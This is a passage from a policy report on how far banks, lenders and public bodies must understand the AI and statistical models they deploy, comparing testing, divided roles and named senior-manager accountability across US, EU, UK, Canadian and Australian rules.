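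A defender of testing can reply that the organisation should test again whenever something changes, and keep testing in case something has changed unnoticed. It can run each new version on a fixed set of cases before release and compare this month's applicants with the people in the original test. It can also check results separately for different groups, since a good average may hide a bad result for one of them. None of these checks requires a hospital or lender to learn the tool's internal logic. This is a good reply, but the view then requires much more than passing a single test at launch.

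Continued testing takes time, however. Suppose a lender makes 500 loans a month and the underlying default rate rises from 4% to 5%. It should expect 25 defaults from each month's loans instead of 20. The monthly figure commonly varies by four or five by chance, so the lender can learn very little from one month's loans. Over a year, or 6,000 loans, the expected number rises from 240 to 300, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. By then the lender has spent a year lending on poor scores, and it must still wait to see whether the last of those loans default.

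Testing the tool on refused applicants is harder still, because the lender has to lend to some of them. The invented lender refused 4,000 applicants, 300 of them only because of a blank income field. If it approved 2% of refused applicants at random, only about six of the 80 extra loans would go to that group. To include 50 of them, it would have to approve about 667 applicants. If the other refused applicants would default at a rate of 20%, the experiment would produce about 125 defaults. Lending only to applicants with blank incomes would be much cheaper, but somebody would first have to suspect that blank incomes mattered.

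### How far American bank supervisors have moved

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. A memo from the law firm Davis Polk, *Key changes under the federal banking agencies’ revised model risk management guidance* (2026), describes the new approach as more principles-based. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, describes the new framework as explicitly non-enforceable and contrasts it with the broader expectation of 2011.

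| Subject | Guidance of 2011 | Guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks concerned | Banks supervised by the issuing agencies, with no size threshold | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Meaning of "model" | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying theories and assumptions | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and rule-based software without an underlying statistical, economic or financial theory are outside |
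| Theory behind the model | Part of the evaluation of conceptual soundness | Important for some models; interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical for others |
| Less important models | A review of each model at least once a year, with more rigour for models that matter more | Identification and monitoring may be enough for immaterial models |
| Use before validation | Validation should begin before first use | Validation generally comes first, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with extra controls |
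| Documentation | Enough detail for an unfamiliar person to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" documentation, with no test of how detailed it must be |
| Purchased models | As much knowledge in-house as possible | An understanding of the model's design, data and performance; outside parties may validate it |
| Failure to follow the guidance | No promise that examiners will refrain from criticism | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

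The change on theory brings the Federal Reserve and its sister agencies closer to the view that tests are enough. In 2011 they treated benchmarking, a comparison of outputs, as part of ongoing monitoring. They now also accept it as a way to assess conceptual soundness. Interpretability measures are a stranger substitute for theory. The agencies don't define them, but the term would naturally cover charts that estimate how much each input affects a score. Many such charts are post-hoc explanations, so a bank might skip the theory and rely on the kind of evidence that both Rudin and Ghassemi's group distrust. The agencies still want reviewers to assess a model's design, however.

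The agencies have accepted the view almost completely for models that a bank considers immaterial. The bank may need only to list such a model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it more important. Materiality depends on the model's purpose and on the bank's exposure, which the bank can measure by the size of a loan portfolio. The agencies also define model risk by its adverse *financial* consequences, whereas their 2011 definition included adverse consequences of any kind. A bank could reasonably classify a model for very small loans as immaterial, even though a refusal might leave an applicant unable to repair the car she drives to work.

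In two sentences on documentation, the agencies say that records can help a bank keep operating, track recommendations and exceptions, and fix problems with a model. These are sensible purposes, but a bank could keep records that serve them and still leave a newcomer unable to work out how the model treats an empty field.

Non-compliance with the guidance has fewer consequences than before. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism, a qualification that the joint text leaves to a footnote. Examiners may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk, and the consultancy KPMG reads the guidance in the same way. An examiner who found that nobody at a bank understood its main credit model would therefore have to connect that ignorance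 to an unsafe practice or a breach of the law before criticising the bank.

The agencies kept much of the older approach. They still call for effective challenge and for users who clearly understand a model's limitations. A bank that extends a model to a new purpose should consider further analysis. For a purchased model, sound practice includes understanding its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, even though the supplier may withhold code, data or methods. The agencies do not explain how a bank can understand data that the supplier withholds. They are also consulting on separate third-party risk guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for comments in November.

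### Trading explainability for performance

In a 2025 paper on AI explainability, the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that helps supervisors around the world, proposed that regulators could allow complex models that are hard to explain if the models perform better and banks have adequate safeguards. This might help banks manage their risks and serve customers better. For models that banks use to calculate their required capital, the Institute suggested restricting complex models to certain kinds of risk and exposure, or applying an output floor.

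An output floor limits how far a model can reduce a bank's capital requirement. If a standard formula requires a bank to hold £100 million and the regulator sets the floor at 70% of that, the bank must hold at least £70 million, even if its own model produces a figure of £50 million. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model without requiring anyone to find the fault. A lender could similarly cap the size of any loan that an opaque model approves. Such a cap protects the lender better than the public, because it does nothing for an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

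### Generative AI and the missing request for information

The American agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the 2026 guidance because these systems are new and changing quickly. Generative AI produces content such as text, and agentic AI can take actions, such as making a payment. Other machine-learned models remain covered. Banks must use their own risk management and governance to decide what controls the excluded systems need. A commentary in American Banker criticised the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns themselves.

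The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said that the three regulators would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that the banking industry welcomed the plan. It also reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said two weeks after the guidance appeared that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future". In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December, so there are no responses from banks or the public to weigh.

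The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap for its own examiners on 4 November 2026, when it published a framework for examining banks' use of "super intelligence", its new name for AI. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It suggests that banks may classify risk by the possible consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much agency they give the system, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions might therefore pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

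Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes explainability as one of many factors in this classification, including whether a decision is reversible and how it affects customers. Banks may adapt the scope and frequency of validation for models that suppliers continuously update, and monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. The law firm notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks.

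Political pressure may yet push supervisors the other way. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of growing AI risks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, October 2026) reported that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain those risks. Closer scrutiny could still mean more testing and stronger controls, without any new requirement that bank staff know how a model reaches its results.

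## The view that the knowledge should be divided among roles and suppliers

A loan officer, an engineer and an auditor may all work with the same credit model, but they make different decisions. The loan officer decides whether to lend to a particular applicant, the engineer decides what to change when the scores become unreliable, and the auditor judges whether the lender is breaking discrimination law. People who want to divide the knowledge conclude that each should have the part they need for their own decisions, and that nobody needs all of it.

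On this view, some of the knowledge can also stay with the supplier. A bank could rely permanently on its supplier to understand the code, provided the supplier passes on what the bank's staff need. Under the American guidance of 2011, by contrast, banks should hold as much of the knowledge as possible themselves.

### Zednik on who needs to know what

The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2019) argues in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that a system is opaque only to particular people, never in itself. He starts from Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be things she could cite to explain what the system did, which vary with her abilities and purpose. A list of a neural network's weights might help a bank's engineer but be useless to everyone else there.

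His main example is a system that scores loan applications. He applies to it six roles that Tomsett and colleagues distinguished in 2018.

| Role | In the loan example | What that person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A teller who enters applications | What each field should contain, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | A back-office employee who decides on the loan | What level of risk a score indicates |
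| Creator | A software engineer | Which variables turn the inputs into the output |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Whether the system has learned to link, say, a foreign birthplace with high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | An earlier applicant whose record helped to train the system | Which of her personal data the training records contain |

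A teller needs to know that the system expects a date of birth with the year first, because entering the day first will not produce a meaningful score. A back-office employee needs to know that a score of 0.794 indicates a relatively high risk in order to use it. Learning the model's weights would not help either employee do this.

Zednik also separates the question of what a system does (which output follows from which inputs) from the question of why it does it (which pattern in the world it has picked up). He illustrates this with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a neural network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks were all taken on a sunny day and those of enemy tanks on a cloudy one, so the network sorted them correctly by the weather. A person feeding in photographs could do that job without knowing this, but an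 officer deciding whether to fire would need to know it.

People can sometimes answer a why-question without examining the inside of the model. An examiner who suspects discrimination could submit the same application twice, changing only the birthplace. Zednik himself says that several roles need to look "out" at the system's environment rather than inside it. For these roles, a supporter of testing could accept most of what the divided view requires. The view also requires that someone be responsible for finding the answer and that the answer reach the person who needs it.

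Zednik goes too far when he says that opacity prevents every kind of stakeholder from doing their job. He is replying to commentators who think it hinders only creators in this way. A label beside the date field would tell the teller everything she needs, and it seems odd to say that the label makes a machine-learned model transparent. But this dispute is largely about the word "transparent". If a label is enough for the teller, the lender can give every new teller her share of the knowledge at almost no cost, which makes the practical proposal more attractive.

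### The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), drew up a similar division with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI* sets out who should help explain an AI-assisted decision to the person it affects.

At a lender, the product manager would first decide what the credit model must do and what explanations it must support, and assess how it might affect applicants. She would remain responsible for the model until the lender retires it. The development team would collect representative data, bring in lending experts, and build and test the model, prioritising interpretable methods. The team must also be able to extract explanations from the model.

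The ICO calls the loan officer an "implementer". If the model is simple, she can read the reasons for a score directly. Otherwise she relies on extra tools, such as one that estimates how much each factor mattered. She weighs this information with other evidence before deciding.

Compliance staff, including the data protection officer, check that the lender follows the law and its own policies. Senior managers are responsible overall for making sure the model is explainable enough for the people it affects. The ICO expects both groups to get assurances from the product manager, which should give them a high-level understanding of the system. Compliance staff need to know more when they deal with an applicant's complaint, because they may have to explain how the lender reached that decision.

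This is a sensible way to divide the work, but a lot depends on the assurances. If the product manager tells a senior manager only that the model "provides the appropriate level of explanation", the senior manager learns that a colleague is satisfied with it, but not which factors the model uses or where it is unreliable. The ICO does not specify how well the product manager must understand the model.

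The ICO expects the buyer to hold more of this knowledge than the divided view might suggest. An organisation that buys a system must still understand how it works and how to get meaningful explanations from it. It should also get enough training from the supplier for its implementers to understand the model. If a ready-made system can't explain its outputs, the organisation may need to run a second model alongside it to provide post-hoc explanations, with the risk of error that Rudin describes. In a small organisation, one person may fill several of these roles.

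The guidance is advice on good practice, and the ICO's *What explaining AI means for your organisation* states that it is not a statutory code. It predates the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law on 19 June 2025, and has been under review since then, according to the ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI*. The Act's data protection provisions are now in force, and the ICO's *Artificial intelligence* page still lists the guidance.

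The ICO has also been revising its separate guidance on automated decisions. The law firm Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) dates the new draft to 31 March 2026, and consultation ran until 29 May. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that, under the draft, organisations should not give people overly technical explanations of algorithms or code. This supports one part of the view that knowledge should be divided, because extra detail can make an explanation less helpful to the person who receives it.

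### The chain in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, divides knowledge between companies as well as within them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess creditworthiness or select job candidates. The provider writes a technical file and a set of instructions. It gives the instructions to the deployer, whose staff oversee the system in use.

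According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, Article 11 requires the technical file in order to demonstrate compliance and give the authorities and official assessment bodies what they need to check it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file, as applicable to each system, and the Commission's *Article 13* does the same for the instructions.

| Subject | Provider's technical file | Instructions for the deployer |
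|---|---|---|
| General logic of the system and its algorithms | Listed | Not listed |
| Main design choices and assumptions | Listed, with the reasons for them | Not listed |
| What the system optimises for | Listed | Not listed, although the intended purpose is |
| Training data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning, where relevant | Relevant information, when appropriate |
| Input data | Specifications, as appropriate | Specifications, when appropriate |
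| Accuracy | Overall and for specific groups | Expected level and what could change it; specific groups when appropriate |
| Interpreting an output | The technical measures that help deployers to do it | Those measures, and further information where applicable |

The provider thus has to document most of what this report calls internal logic, but the Act doesn't list the central parts among the things a deployer must receive. A lender that knows a system's purpose but not what it optimises for could easily be misled. A supplier might give the purpose of its score as "assessing creditworthiness" when it had trained the model to predict a missed payment within twelve months. Some people who miss a payment later repay in full, but a loan officer who knew only the stated purpose might treat them as likely to default.

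Both lists are minimums, so a provider may tell its customers more. Article 13 also requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A recital, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, goes further and calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system works and what its strengths and limitations are, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A deployer could cite this recital when asking for the general logic, but recitals help people to interpret the law and do not create duties. The Act also gives some people affected by decisions a right to an explanation, which a deployer may struggle to provide from the instructions alone.

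The last part of the chain is the person who oversees the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to supply the system in a form that enables overseers to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override the output or stop the system, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated results. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

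An overseer therefore needs to know where a tool stops being reliable, but she may not need to know its general rule. Article 26 also covers only part of what American bank supervisors meant by effective challenge. It requires the overseer to have competence and authority but leaves out incentives, so it does not prevent her employer from paying her by the number of applications she clears.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

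The EU amended the Act on 8 July 2026 and weakened a more general duty in Article 4. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. AI literacy means enough skill and knowledge to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A general course might provide that without covering any particular tool.

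The amendments did not change Article 26's requirement that overseers be competent. A lender could therefore satisfy Article 4 with a well-designed course even if one loan officer learned very little from it, but it could not properly appoint her to oversee its credit model.

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the duties on files, instructions and oversight will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. A private lender that started using a credit score in November 2027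 could keep using it for years without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act.

The amendments also cover cases where a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one and becomes the new provider. Under Article 25, the original provider must then give it enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failures, and targeted access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Other suppliers whose models or components go into a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider what information and access they will supply, with an exception for some free and open-source components. Failure to meet these duties can now lead to a fine.

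Dividing knowledge by legal role can give strangely different rights to lenders that use AI for the same purpose. A lender that adapts a general-purpose system to score loan applicants may be entitled to documentation and technical access, because it has become a provider. A lender that buys a finished credit score is entitled only to the instructions, even if it relies on the score just as heavily. The law treats them differently because the first lender has to answer for the design, but the second lender's staff will face many of the same questions from applicants.

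### Reviewers in California and model roles in Canada

In California, whether the rules on automated decisions apply can depend on what a reviewer knows. The state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, approved these rules on 24 July 2025, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* gave 1 January 2026 as their expected start date. They cover technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The CPPA removed references to AI from the text but denied that this created a loophole, since the rules apply whatever technology a business uses.

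A tool substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, must review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

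Zednik's back-office employee would pass the first part of the quoted test, since he knows what a score of 0.794 indicates. He doesn't need to know how the model calculated it. The second part may require more, because a reviewer who weighs a score against other information also needs to know what the score leaves out, as Rudin's judges do with COMPAS. It is unclear from the test whether a review without that knowledge would count. A business has a financial reason to want it to count, because a tool with adequate human involvement falls outside the definition.

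Canada's Guideline E-23 on model risk, issued by the federal supervisor of banks and insurers, assigns roles over a model's whole life. In the 2017 version, written for deposit-taking institutions, the owner selects a model and coordinates its development, testing, monitoring and documentation. The developer builds the model, and the reviewer assesses it. The approver considers the reviewer's findings and decides whether the institution may use the model. Users rely on its output in business decisions. These definitions mainly describe tasks, but a reviewer could hardly assess a model without understanding its design, while an approver could rely on the review. A revised version, due to take effect in May 2027, extends the guideline to other federally regulated institutions, including insurers.

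### Named people in the Australian government

In the *Accountability* step of the Australian government's AI assurance framework, the Digital Transformation Agency asks government bodies to identify the people responsible for three aspects of an AI system: how the body uses the system's outputs, including any decisions based on them; monitoring its performance and safety, including looking for errors and bias; and governing the data used to train, test or run it. The agency recommends that the same person should not hold all three roles, where feasible.

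None of the three officers is responsible for knowing how the system reaches its results. The Digital Transformation Agency wants them to be suitably senior, skilled and qualified, and an agency might appoint people who have this knowledge. It also wants operators to understand the system's capabilities and limitations and to interpret its outputs properly. It asks agencies to describe how they train operators, whether they assess them, and how they tell them about changes to the system.

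Compared with the ICO's scheme, this step makes it easier to find out who is to blame for a bad decision or a missed error. It is less helpful to an official who wants to know why a system treats two similar benefit claims differently. The person who governs the data may know where the records came from, and the person who monitors performance may know how often such claims go wrong, but neither has to know how the system combines the facts of a claim.

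### When nobody can join the parts

An organisation that divides the knowledge can miss a fault even when its staff know all the relevant facts between them. Suppose the invented lender had given everyone a suitable share. The clerk who receives applications knows that some people leave the income field blank. The engineer knows that the software treats a blank as zero, and the loan officer knows that the lender refuses anyone with no income. All three can do their jobs as described, and the lender still wrongly refuses 300 people. To notice the fault, someone would have to put the three facts together.

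The problem is harder when the engineer works for a supplier. The supplier may not know how many of the lender's applicants leave the field blank, and the lender may not know what the software does with a blank. Under the AI Act, the instructions should cover input data when appropriate, so a careful supplier would warn its customers to fill in every field. Deployers must also monitor the system and, where relevant, report to the provider. But the invented lender would have had nothing to report if it had monitored only defaults.

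Assigning roles on paper does not solve this. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that teams asked to document human oversight point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart can show that the lender has a clerk, an engineer and a loan officer, but not that they have ever discussed a blank field.

Supporters of the divided view can answer that the organisation should appoint a coordinator or keep all the parts in a single file. The ICO's guidance comes closest to providing both inside the deploying organisation. Its product manager stays with the system from the first requirements until its retirement, and an organisation must be able to produce its documentation and test records if the ICO audits it. The model owner in Canada's 2017 guideline is also a coordinator and is responsible for documentation.

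Under the AI Act, the provider keeps the fullest file. The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires providers to have a record-keeping system and an accountability framework that sets out what managers and other staff are responsible for. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced a European standard to help providers meet that article. VDE, a German technical association, says the 2025 draft gives responsibility to top management and defines roles throughout the organisation. Article 26 contains no such framework for deployers, who are free to organise oversight as they like. A lender could have several competent overseers, each responsible for one branch, but nobody who compares what they notice.

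California's test is for deciding whether one human reviewer was properly involved in a decision, so it doesn't need a coordinator. A coordinator is more necessary for the three Australian roles, particularly if three different people hold them, but the accountability step doesn't require one. An Australian agency could give the job to the officer responsible for using the outputs, and a British bank could give it to one of the senior managers who are already personally accountable for parts of its business.

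A coordinator doesn't have to know everything her colleagues know. She could ask the clerk, the engineer and the loan officer to follow one application together from the form to the decision, and if she picked one with a blank income field, they would probably find the fault in an afternoon. But she would have to think of picking one with a blank field. She might learn from a file that the software converts blanks to zeros, if the engineer had thought to record it and she had read that far. A coordinator who knows enough about the software to suspect that blanks matter is already close to the kind of employee that supporters of in-house knowledge want.

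## The view that a named senior manager should answer for it

People who hold this view want one named senior manager to answer personally for each AI tool. They argue that if her job and savings are at risk, she will make sure somebody understands the tool before anything goes wrong. She can insist on an engineer's time, while a coordinator would have to ask the engineer's boss for it. She can also hire an outside reviewer, refuse to sign a contract until the supplier explains how its software treats missing answers, and take a tool out of use.

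The senior manager doesn't have to understand how the tool works herself. The head of an airline can't repair a jet engine, but she can employ people who can and give them the authority to ground a plane.

Naming one person also matters because, on a committee of six, each member can assume that one of the others has read the validation report. A manager can even benefit from never having asked how a tool works, since she can later say that she didn't know. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame for failures by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Its proposals led to the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

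The argument works only if the manager expects ignorance to count against her. If she thinks a year of good monitoring reports will protect her, she has a reason to collect reports instead of learning the tool's internal logic. Much therefore depends on what the regulator will ask her afterwards.

### How the UK regime works

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes how firms make senior managers accountable. A firm allocates responsibility for its key areas to senior managers, applies for the regulator's approval of each manager, and records what each is accountable for in a Statement of Responsibilities.

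A large bank might give consumer lending to one senior manager, technology to a second and risk to a third. An AI credit model involves all three, and the regime has no separate post for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard suggests that each senior manager may answer for the tools in their own area, although regulators are likely to look first at the head of operations. At a small lender, the only approved senior managers may be the directors and the heads of compliance and money-laundering reporting, so the person who runs lending may not be one.

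Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to control her area effectively and keep it within the rules. She may delegate, but only to a suitable person whose work she oversees. The FCA's guidance on its conduct rules gives examples of managers who fall short, such as one who approves transactions without understanding the risks well enough and one who accepts a subordinate's implausible explanation without testing it. Managers who lack expertise may need to get an independent opinion. These standards describe fairly well how a head of lending might go wrong with a credit model, though they weren't written with AI in mind.

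If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can take action against the senior manager herself. To do so under what lawyers call the duty of responsibility, it must show that:

1. she was a senior manager at the time;
2. the firm breached a regulatory requirement;
3. she was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
4. she did not take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it.

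Parliament intended to make senior bankers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea in 2016 and left the burden of proof with the regulator.

Suppose the regulator discovers that the invented lender refused 300 people because they left the income field blank. The regulator must first identify a breach, perhaps of the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It must then show that a reasonable head of lending would have prevented the refusals, for instance by having someone submit incomplete applications before launch. The head of lending could lose even if she understood the model's formula perfectly. If she had commissioned careful tests that happened to miss the fault, she could win without understanding the formula at all.

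The regulator can also act against a manager for breaking a conduct rule when the firm has broken none, provided she was personally at fault. In theory, it could discipline someone for approving a model without trying to understand its risks, even if the model had worked well so far.

### One person for model risk

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, expects a bank to name the most appropriate senior manager to take overall responsibility for its model risk framework. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, in force since May 2024, sets out what this manager has to do. She has to put policies in place, assign roles, make sure that models receive independent validation and effective challenge, provide enough staff and systems for this work, and act on what validators and auditors find.

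The PRA's senior manager, unlike the American model owner, answers for the arrangements that cover all of a bank's models, of which a large bank could have hundreds. She can't know how each one works, and the PRA doesn't expect her to. Her job is to run a system in which qualified people examine the models and can get them changed. This is close to what supporters of named accountability want, since it makes one person responsible if the organisation fails to understand its models.

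The PRA also tells banks to consider how complex a model is when deciding how closely to examine it. For newer techniques, the assessment of complexity may take into account how easily people can interpret and explain the model. A bank that can't explain a model therefore has a reason to validate it more thoroughly, but doesn't have to reject it.

Addleshaw Goddard lists SS1/23 among the existing rules that regulators believe can deal with AI. But SS1/23 covers only banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. A consumer lender outside its scope is still subject to the senior managers regime, but not to SS1/23's more specific duty.

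### What regulators told Parliament about understanding

The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry into AI in financial services in February 2025. In October it questioned officials from the FCA and the Bank of England, and UK Parliament's transcript shows that they used the word "understand" in different ways.

John Grady, an MP, asked whether senior managers properly understood the risks and whether firms needed a new post for AI. David Geale of the FCA replied that "I did not understand it" is not a defence. He said managers should understand what they are deploying or what they are "seeking to achieve". He thought the existing posts were sufficient.

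In the second half of that answer, Geale withdraws much of the first. The head of lending in the invented example knew exactly what she was seeking to achieve, which was a default rate of 4%. Geale also said that firms should be able to measure and demonstrate their outcomes, but she could have done that with figures that left out everyone she had refused. Under his alternative test, a manager can answer for a tool by knowing its purpose and results, which is very close to the view that tested performance is enough.

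Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said that for a material risk "your level of understanding has to be almost full", while a small risk calls for less. He also said that nobody fully understands what happens inside these models. To reconcile the two, he listed ways to limit the danger, such as testing a model for surprises, comparing it with a simplified version of itself and having a switch to turn it off. Some of these would help a bank understand how its model works, but the switch would only help it stop a model it did not understand.

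Jessica Rusu of the FCA, who had worked on credit decisions, gave the most specific answer. She said a lender would need to understand and record which variables were most predictive. That would be a useful minimum for the head of lending. It might have shown her that income mattered a great deal, but not that the software treated an empty box as zero.

Tom Mutton, also from the Bank, thought it especially important to know when a model changes. He told the MPs that, as he recalled, 34% of firms had said they lacked a full understanding of their models, but in the Bank's survey 34% said they had a full understanding.

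One exchange shows that a senior person could usefully know which assumptions a model depends on without being able to build it. Chris Coghlan, another MP, had audited an investment bank's models for collateralised debt obligations in 2007. These securities pooled many loans and sold the income in layers, and the safest layers lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted. Coghlan said he had no idea what was in the models and doubted that anyone at the bank did, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. Hall replied that the banks that lost heavily had misjudged how likely mortgages were to default together and had not realised how much depended on that assumption.

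A pool of 100 loans, each with a 5% chance of default, shows the effect. If borrowers default independently, the chance of more than 15 defaults is below one in 10,000. If they all default together or not at all, the chance is one in 20. A director with no advanced mathematics could have asked which assumption would do the most damage if it were wrong, and a good answer would have fitted on one page.

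The committee published its report on 20 January 2026, according to UK Parliament's *AI in financial services* (2025). It asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and on the accountability of senior managers. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) described the guidance on accountability as covering how much senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee, but the committee asked what level of assurance the regime expects from them. A manager can get assurance from someone else's report, so the FCA could fully answer the committee's question without saying how much managers must understand.

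The responses came out on 16 April. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the regulators proposed no AI-specific rules and that the FCA instead committed to publishing examples of good and poor practice.

### The Mills Review

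Sheldon Mills delivered his report in July 2026, after 140 written submissions. No firm argued for changing the regime's model of accountability, but many were considering how to keep complying as they automated more of their work. Mills sorted uses of AI by the role left to the human and judged how well the regime would work for each.

| Human's role | Example from the review | How the regime copes |
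|---|---|---|
| Operator | An analyst asks AI to summarise a customer's file | Effectively |
| Collaborator | An investigator and AI build a money-laundering case together | Effectively |
| Consultant | AI recommends decisions on business loans, and underwriters guide the unusual cases | Effectively, though people may need to challenge the output |
| Approver | AI prepares a regulatory return, and a senior manager signs it | Accountability remains clear, but oversight becomes harder |
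| Observer | AI monitors customers' outcomes and chooses how to intervene, while a committee oversees the results | Accountability remains clear but is harder to exercise, and firms will struggle to show meaningful human control |

Mills also argues that personal accountability under the regime could restrain a firm that wants growth above all else. A firm racing its rivals to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a senior manager can't treat the end of her career that way. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026), however, quotes the lawyer Matt Gregory as saying that the regime comes under stress when humans become observers.

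The scale measures what people do but does not cover what they know. Mills says that adding AI to a process that is already automatic, such as assessing loan applications, does not change the human's role. A lender that replaced a ten-line scorecard with a neural network would therefore stay where it was on the scale. But the head of lending, who could have read the scorecard in five minutes, might never learn what rule the network follows. For credit decisions, accountability could come under strain without any of the movement along the scale that Mills recommends the FCA monitor.

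Mills discusses knowledge when he lists the people firms will need. He wants staff who can understand "AI-enabled journeys", specialists who can challenge automated work, and supervisors who can interpret how a system behaves. He also wants "senior managers who can evidence reasonable steps in automated environments". He thus leaves understanding and challenge to other people and expects senior managers to prove that they did enough.

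His recommendations are divided in the same way. He suggests that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show that they have taken reasonable steps, and that it expect more of firms in monitoring, continued testing and controls that detect unusual behaviour. He also wants regulators to support better methods of explaining models. He says firms that can demonstrate "explainability where needed" will be able to use AI more confidently, but he doesn't say when it is needed.

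He is more exact about the people who watch a system. He writes that firms must be clear about what such a person should do, what information she receives, when she can intervene, and how she records a challenge and passes a problem upwards. Saying that a person remains "in the loop" will not be enough. A head of lending who made sure of all this would probably find more faults than one who only appointed somebody to watch the model.

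### The FCA's examples and its statement on agents

The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), subtitled "good practice and areas for improvement", appeared on 19 October. It draws on the regulator's supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out new tools. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins describes the examples as a way to help firms apply existing rules.

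The FCA warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). It also urged firms to focus on resilience and on outcomes for consumers (Prickett, 2026, *UK FCA publishes report on good and bad uses of AI*). A firm can measure its resilience and its consumers' outcomes without knowing how a model works.

David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the findings did little to clarify what the regulator expects. The headline of his Investment Week article (*BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026) says that AI exposes an "accountability gap" in senior management.

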